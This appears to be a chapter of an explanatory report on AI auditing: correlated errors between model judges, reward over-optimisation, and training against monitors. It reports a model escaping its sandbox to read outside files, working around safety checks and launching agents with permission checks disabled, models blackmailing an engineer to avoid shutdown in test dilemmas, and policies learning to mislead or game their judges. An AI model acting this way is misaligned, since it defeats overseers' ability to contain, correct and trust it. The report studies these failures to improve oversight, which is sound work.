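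Anthropic adds several checks that don't rely on a model's verdict alone. According to the September card, the company ran most evaluations in-house, but outside evaluators also tested the model, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it. METR, an AI safety research organisation, examined the model's ability to automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of low risk. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the November card also includes METR's work on capabilities.

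Another outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Anthropic's monitoring of real use inside the company also found cases in which the model worked around safety checks or started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, 2,300 audit sessions could easily contain none.

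In the same card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The automated audit had found Mythos 5.1 slightly better behaved overall than Mythos 5, so the higher rating came from evidence about what Claude models had done, not from a worse score by the judge.

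## Do different models make different mistakes?

A developer who doesn't trust a model to review its own work can have a different model review it. How much this helps depends on whether the second model errs on different cases. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when some promoted *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never fail on the same input.

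### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. It failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from that of a carefully checked reference program.

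Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, where chance would predict about two, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the joint failures. The programmers made similar mistakes in geometry. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

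Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who championed N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small, and they cited UCLA experiments that had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no sign that UCLA had tested whether programs failed independently. Finding few identical faults doesn't show independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study in which one of the critics had taken part. It examined 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

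Another objection was that programs that fail on the same input do little harm unless they give the same wrong answer, since the computer can detect disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. In a safety audit, two judges that are both wrong about an unsafe case give the same wrong answer, because both have labeled it safe.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson rejected only the reliability estimates that assume independence, not the method itself.

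Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, which worked through five coding tools and produced 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

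Programs written with different coding tools often failed in the same way. Of the 158 pairs from different tools in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131, but much of that reduction came from outvoting one bad program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

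### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose two judges examine unsafe cases. Most are easy to recognise as unsafe, but one in ten is hard. On any given case, the judges err independently. The invented figures below show the result.

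| Kind of unsafe case | Share of cases | Chance that each judge misses it | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All cases together | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each judge misses 10% of the cases overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 1%. They both miss 3.25%, nearly all of it on the hard cases. The excess of 2.25 points is the variance of the miss rate from case to case, which would be zero only if every case were equally hard. The error correlation here is 0.25, although the judges share nothing except the cases. Gorbett and colleagues measured about the same correlation between language models from different families, so a correlation of this size doesn't by itself show that two models learned from the same data.

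The effect on reliability can be large. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the voting system must fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed when inputs vary in difficulty by a plausible amount. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

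By the same arithmetic, if the second judge found a different tenth of the cases hard, only 0.75% of all cases would be missed by both judges, fewer than if their errors were independent. Later theorists of N-version programming therefore proposed deliberately giving teams different methods, hoping the teams would find different inputs hard.

### Two ways to measure shared mistakes

Language models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on a benchmark with three wrong answers per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 open models on a second benchmark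 with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

More accurate models agreed more often. On the first benchmark, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

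*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, which compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from their accuracy alone. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, that is 14.7 points above chance out of a possible 34.7, which gives a score of 0.42. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each answer.

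More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too. Some of the convergence may be harmless. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors fall on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing a mistake.

Two strong models can become more similar and still make fewer errors in common. Suppose two judges, one used to train a policy and the other to audit it, each accept 20% of unsafe cases, with an error correlation of 0.25. By the formula for false agreement, both accept 8%. If their successors each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.4, both accept 4.6%. But the auditor now misses 46% of the trainer's mistakes, up from 40%. This matters because the unsafe behavior left after training is likely to be the kind the trainer mistakenly accepts.

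Similarity between models also biases grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet when the same questions were multiple-choice, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, and this held after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The bias therefore extends beyond a model's own answers to those of unrelated models that make similar mistakes.

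Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of another model, the judge. This overrated models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct, and underrated stronger models, because they lost credit wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

### Judges that work differently

The models in both studies are now old, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much the same with models from autumn 2026. They compared language-model judges with two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. All the models judged the same 5,003 human-labelled items against written criteria.

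The language models usually repeated the decision models' confident errors, despite their different design. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

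Rao and Callison-Burch also tried sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even with the cut-off for "uncertain" chosen in hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. On most of the graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Changing the judge wouldn't supply those conventions, which may partly explain why the gain was small.

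Some reported correlations overstate how much models share avoidable mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Error was measured as the forecast minus the outcome, so even perfect forecasters can have correlated errors. If three of them forecast a series of fair coin tosses, they would all say 50% each time, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. Human forecasters did much better than the models on the same questions, so at least some of the models' shared error was avoidable.

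### Pairing models from different families

The usual advice is to choose an auditor from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this advice by having 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. The researchers obtained most of the verdicts with *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

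Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

One reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest is the overlap expected by chance from the two judges' error rates, which changing families doesn't reduce. Among the three families with more than one model, the chance overlap stayed at about 5% of false claims, while the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% within families to 3.8% across them. The other two families had one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs, so their extra errors offset some of the benefit of changing families.

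False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, varying far more than the averages did. A developer would learn more by testing a particular pair on cases like the ones it will judge than by checking which company made the models.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Such a test normally requires knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial substitute, the *consistency floor*, which uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

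Suppose two judges examine 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the developer knows that false agreement is at least 6%. This floor excludes the other four pairs because in each of them at least one judge rejected the true claim and so didn't contradict itself.

The hardest of these errors to find is a *shared flip*, in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their verdicts are consistent, so the developer can't distinguish them from correct ones without an answer key. The method can therefore give a minimum number of errors but no useful maximum, because as far as the developer can tell, everything on which two consistent judges agree might be false.

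On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false. The floor could establish only 2% to 11%. It is even less informative about probes trained to treat opposite claims consistently, because their errors are mostly flips, in which a probe accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. A low floor may therefore mean that two judges share few errors, or that they share errors without contradicting themselves. The floor is also not guaranteed to hold if both claims in a pair are true or both are false.

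A judge's confidence helps locate the errors that the floor misses. The researchers ranked jointly accepted claims by the less confident probe's margin. About 23% of the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A person with time to check only some of the agreed verdicts could start with the least certain ones.

### Nine judges and two votes

A developer might try many judges if one extra judge adds little independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much separate information nine models from seven families provided. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

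The measure comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one household reveals less about a city than interviewing ten strangers. Averaging *k* independent errors divides their variance by *k*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance falls by a smaller factor, which is the effective number of judges:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli recorded which items each of the nine judges got wrong and calculated the correlation between errors for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation, *r*, was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. As judges are added, this figure approaches 1/*r*, so at the same correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

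The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways.

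Item difficulty explains part of this, as Eckhardt and Lee would expect, but apparently only a small part. Kohli grouped the items by how much people had disagreed about them, and the grouping accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. However, the models may find different items hard than people do. Some of their "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

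*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, reports a similar count for a larger panel. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did better than each of its individual judges.

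The effective number can also make a panel look better than it is, because it depends only on pairs of judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all 67 of its models were wrong at once, in which case no method of choosing among their answers can help. On open-ended questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied. It almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, even though some had the same content as the open-ended ones. With so many models, at least one will usually pick the right option, if only by luck.

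A panel's disagreements may be more useful to an auditor than its verdicts. On Kohli's main task, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. If people had correctly settled every split verdict, only those 29 errors would have remained, compared with 282 for the best judge alone, but people would have had to review 681 items. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

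### Averaging several reward models

Developers have used the same idea in training. They build several reward models and train the policy on a combination of their scores, so that no single model's quirks determine what the policy learns. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, compared two ways of making the reward models in an ensemble differ. One was to build them on separately pretrained language models. The other was to start from the same pretrained model and vary only the random settings of fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which a reward model learns human preferences.

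Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained starting point. Models acquire many of their tendencies in pretraining, so members with a shared starting point begin with the same ones. But neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that all its members had in common, and policies could still exploit those errors.

Averaging several scoring models doesn't remove the errors they share. In the earlier example of 100 equally good policies, the winner's score from a single model was about 2.5 points too high. If the company instead averages five such models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score is still about 1.9 points too high. Half of each model's error variance is common to all five, and averaging reduces only the other half. With an unlimited number of models, the score would still be about 1.8 points too high.

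According to Gorbett and colleagues, Afrin and Shihab showed in 2026 that averaging evaluators' scores doesn't remove an error they all share, and that the error can't be detected from the scores. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help either, since every evaluator gives the same inflated score. The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as real outcomes or a human's check.

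### When a more accurate auditor beats a more different one

A developer often has to choose between a strong model related to the trainer and a weaker one that is less related. The table applies the false-agreement formula to a trainer that wrongly accepts 10% of unsafe cases. The error rates are invented, but the correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them.

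| Auditor | Unsafe cases it accepts | Error correlation with the trainer | Share of the trainer's mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer itself | 10% | 1 | 100% |
| Same family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 42% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 33% |
| Same family, half the errors | 5% | 0.36 | 29% |
| Different family, twice the errors | 20% | 0.26 | 51% |

Using any second model as the auditor gives the largest gain. After that, halving the auditor's error rate helps slightly more than changing families, and a model from a different family is a worse choice if it makes twice as many errors. More accurate models also tend to share more errors, which reduces their advantage. In this example, the more accurate model from the trainer's family would remain the better choice until its correlation with the trainer reached about 0.43.

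When Gorbett's team replaced the models' written verdicts with probes, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes made fewer mistakes. The probes' errors were still at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts. A probe trained to recognise truth was also better at finding shared errors than a detector built for that purpose.

Using an auditor that differs from the trainer matters more when a developer knows what the trainer is missing. A larger simulator trained on the cup company's recordings would still be wrong about the rim pinch, even if it judged other grips well. A scale under the shelf can't judge grips, but it would register every cup that failed to arrive. Comparing overall error rates would not reveal this advantage. To compare auditors properly, the company would have to collect unsafe cases that the original simulator had wrongly accepted and count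 how many each auditor caught.

Relying on chance is a poor way to get an auditor with the right strengths. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for conditions that would defeat both of their designs and then change one, rather than expecting separately made designs to have different flaws. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly propose that, for AI judges, new decision models be built specifically to get right what language models get wrong.

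## Does an auditor stay reliable when its verdicts guide training?

A good auditor stays as accurate as it was if the developer only uses its verdicts to reject policies that fail. If the developer instead trains a policy until it passes, training will exploit the auditor's mistakes just as it exploited the trainer's.

A held-out auditor can therefore be useful even if it shares some of the trainer's errors, because training has not pushed the policy to exploit the auditor's other errors.

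### How much a pass is worth

The Alignment Forum essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of the policies a company trains are safe, and its auditor passes 90% of safe policies and 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 policies, 9 safe and 9 unsafe ones pass, so a policy that passes has a 50% chance of being safe.

Now suppose the company trains all 100 policies against the auditor until they pass. In the worst case, the 90 unsafe ones learn to pass but stay unsafe. All 100 then pass although only 10 are safe, so a pass is no evidence of safety.

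Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (share of safe policies that pass ÷ share of unsafe policies that pass)

With the held-out auditor, a safe policy is nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the odds that a policy is safe from 1:9 to 1:1. Once the company has trained on the auditor's verdicts, safe and unsafe policies always pass, so a pass leaves the odds at 1:9.

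An auditor that resembles the trainer gives weaker evidence. In an earlier example, a separate auditor missed 33% of the trainer's mistakes. If the auditor here passes the same share of unsafe policies, a policy that passes has a 23% chance of being safe, which is still more than twice the 10% the company started with.

A held-out auditor helps much less if safe policies are very rare. If 1% of policies are safe, and a safe policy is twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, a pass raises the chance that a policy is safe to about 2%.

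### The reward rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a reward model's scores become less reliable as a language model is trained to raise them. Having people grade enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model's score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each smaller model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*.

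They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores change the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the answers from those of the original model using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *d* is its square root, the true score *R*, counted from zero at the start, follows these formulas:

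best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both come from fitting the data. In the first formula, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, for example, picking the best of about 150 answers would give the highest true score, and picking the best of 24 million would be no better than picking at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

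If the reward model's errors were only well-behaved random noise, as in the optimizer's curse example, the true score would keep rising, but more slowly than the reward. The fall in the true score suggests that optimisation also exploited other kinds of error, such as blind spots, or that the noise was sometimes extreme.

More training data for the reward model improved the true score and narrowed the gap between it and the reward model's score. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original language model had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Training without a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences.

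Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. If the reward model learned from *M* comparisons and the developer allows a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Raising *K* much beyond log *M* therefore adds risk without increasing the achievable gain. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log *M*) by about 40%. In experiments over that range, the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest true score, although plain log *M* fitted nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues also treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

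### When held-out judges notice the problem and when they miss it

Language-model judges show the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for medical answers, and a panel of three stronger models from different developers graded the same answers without affecting training. Judged by the panel's majority, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the rubric's criteria before training. During training, its reward climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, all three panel members rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end.

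When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly credited criteria, with no upward trend. Scores on an independent medical benchmark supported the panel's verdicts. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

A held-out judge can detect over-optimisation even if it is biased. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores up or down by the same amount, so it can't make the held-out judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. If the scores don't diverge, that is weaker evidence that the policy isn't over-optimising, since it may be exploiting an error that both judges share.

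Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report a case like this. Policies trained with simple judges followed Gao's pattern. But some policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also scored very well with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which hadn't supplied the reward. The researchers read the answers and found that these policies had learned to mislead the judges. GPT-OSS-120B wasn't fully separate from the training judges, because they had learned from examples it labelled. Both held-out judges also come from OpenAI, and a judge from another developer might have done better.

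A held-out judge can also confirm that a gain is real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent by repeatedly revising its instructions and scoring the results with language models. On 12 new tasks, those judges measured a gain of 0.069, while a judge from another model family measured 0.129. The sample is small, and revising instructions probably gives an agent less opportunity to exploit a judge than retraining does.

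### A model that trains on its own majority vote

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of sharing, in which the policy is its own trainer. A language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem and earned a reward for each one that matched the most common answer. The training did not use an answer key.

At first this worked well. Accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of the three training sets it matched the peak from training with the correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end the model was writing nearly random text, followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Its reward jumped when accuracy collapsed, because identical answers always agree. A developer using the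 majority vote as an audit would have seen near-perfect scores just as the model failed.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding a model's most likely answer pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, whether or not it is right. Training this way helps if the model already gives the right answer 60% of the time, but if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, training will usually make the mistake permanent.

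Shafayat and colleagues found that a small amount of ground truth was enough to avoid the collapse. They set aside 1% of the harder problems, about 174, with correct answers. Stopping training when accuracy on these peaked avoided the collapse and gave nearly the best results on the other test sets. Training also stayed stable when the votes came from a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy still makes mistakes, but updates to the policy don't change its verdicts.

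Later results suggest that the collapse is common but not inevitable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except one specialised in mathematics failed under long training on its own votes or confidence. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when its confidence supplied the reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) describes the conditions under which voting can replace verification as unsettled.

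### Two ways to improve the same test score

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on a test of such dilemmas after further training on different datasets. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

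| Further training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

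The models in the last two rows have the same test score but behaved differently in separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in one of them, although its training data looked much less like the test.

Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

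The evidence comes from one company's models, and the automated audits depend on a language model's judgement. The experiment also gives some support for sharing a model. Claude drafted the advice data and then revised the answers, and without that final revision the rate was 19% instead of 1%. A model can apparently help train a closely related model well if the developer has another way to check the result.

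Even a test that still works covers only some kinds of misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with new scenarios, describes four further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Optimising against an auditor by accident

A developer can optimise against an auditor without using its verdicts as a reward. Suppose the developer saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the policy from different points in training) and releases the one with the best audit score. The auditor will, on average, have overrated that checkpoint because of the optimizer's curse.

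Repeatedly revising and re-auditing a policy has a similar effect. Suppose an unsafe policy has a 10% chance of passing an audit, and each revision gives it a fresh 10% chance without making it safer. It then has a 65% chance of passing at least once in 10 audits, and an 88% chance in 20.

In the Alignment Forum essay, the company avoids this problem by discarding each policy that fails and training a new one using a different idea. If the ideas are independent, a pass still means a 50% chance of safety, however many policies failed first. A reply to the essay, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ideas from the same research community are unlikely to be independent, so each failure should lower the company's confidence in the remaining ideas.

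This can make a large difference. Suppose the company's approach is equally likely to produce safe policies 20% of the time or never. The average is still 10%, and a policy that passes the first audit still has a 50% chance of being safe. But if the first nine policies fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only a 21% chance of being safe. A developer who reports the pass should therefore also report the failures.

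Verdicts can also enter training by mistake. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for errors that exposed its models' written reasoning to training pressure. Redwood argues that a developer who relies on safety evaluations needs more dependable procedures.

An auditor can become less accurate even if its verdicts are never used in training. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research trained a small model against one check at a time and measured how well the others, which were held out of training, still worked. Training against a weak check sometimes made the held-out checks less accurate, while training against a strong one tended to improve most of them. The researchers used one model and one kind of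 task, with few runs for each comparison, so they advise against relying on any single figure. They also note that checking during training can catch this decline early, but that acting on the results too often turns the held-out check into a training target.

A pass rate alone won't show that an auditor is detecting a smaller share of bad cases. If 97% of cases pass, there are no false alarms, and the auditor detects 99% of bad cases, then about 3% of all cases are bad. If it detects only 60%, then 5% are bad, and if training has cut its detection rate to 10%, then 30% are bad. *calibrating alignment evals* proposes training known faults into models to measure what share of them an evaluation detects.

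### A budget for repeated audits

Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse a *holdout set*, test cases kept apart from the training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a developer can safely reuse a holdout set by limiting how much each test reveals about it.

One of their arguments relies only on counting. Suppose a fresh test has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving a badly misleading result. Once the developer has seen ten pass-or-fail verdicts, there are 1,024 possible sequences of verdicts, and each could have led to a different policy. The chance of a badly misleading result on the next test is then at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After 20 verdicts there are more than a million possible sequences, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

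Detailed scores use up the allowance much faster. A score with three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values, so two such scores reveal roughly as much as 20 verdicts. Predictable verdicts reveal less. If a developer runs 100 tests and at most two fail, only 5,051 sequences of verdicts are possible, and the chance of a misleading result is at most about 0.5%.

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ, the method returns the holdout result with random noise added. The developer can make a very large number of comparisons as long as the results rarely differ, because the method limits only the number of differences. That limit grows with the square of the number of held-out cases, so doubling the holdout set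 roughly quadruples it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a related method that works for a wider range of hypotheses.

These guarantees cover only overfitting to a particular set of test cases. If a learned judge never detects a slipping cup, Thresholdout would report that the two sets of results agree.

### The case for acting on a warning

Keeping an auditor out of training wastes chances to fix the system when its warnings go unused. If a testing laboratory told the cup company that rim pinches slip, it would be absurd to keep selling the arm unfixed just to preserve the value of the next test.

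The reply to the Alignment Forum essay uses the same odds formula to argue that training on an auditor makes its verdicts less informative but may also make more of the policies safe, and that the second effect can outweigh the first. In the example of 100 policies, 81 unsafe ones fail the first audit. If training makes 40 of those safe and teaches the other 41 only to pass, 50 of the 100 policies are safe, and a policy that passes is as likely to be safe as one that passed the held-out auditor. If training makes more than 40 safe, the company does better by using the verdicts in training.

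Keeping the auditor out of training is also expensive. Only 18 of the original 100 policies pass, so the company has to train between five and six policies, on average, to get one that passes. A developer whose training runs are very expensive may be able to afford only one or two.

Other researchers support some use of warnings in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to this, but acknowledges that such training also favours misbehaviour the monitor misses. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that developers can use a detector to test possible remedies, and that this works better with a more robust detector. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that light training on a monitor's verdicts improved AI agents, but training against a monitor can teach a model to pass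 the monitor's checks rather than behave well.

All 100 policies pass the audit whether training has fixed 40 of them or none, so the company can't tell from the auditor which has happened. A developer therefore has the strongest case for acting on one auditor's warnings when it has ground truth or a second auditor in reserve.

A developer can also use a warning to look for the cause of a problem instead of training directly on the cases that revealed it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had misbehaved largely because its safety training was almost all ordinary chat, with no examples of software tool use. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the existing exercises reduced misbehaviour on the test, though the exercises never required using the tools. The researchers still compared many remedies by their scores on that test, which made some optimisation against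 it unavoidable, so the separate audits were better evidence that the remedies had worked.

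## How much real-world testing does an independent check need?

Real outcomes are the only check that shares none of a learned model's errors, because no model produces them. A cup pinched by the rim slips on a real tray even if the model's training recordings never show a slip. People still have to notice what happened and record it correctly, and if a developer uses a language model to score the trials, that model's errors enter the results.

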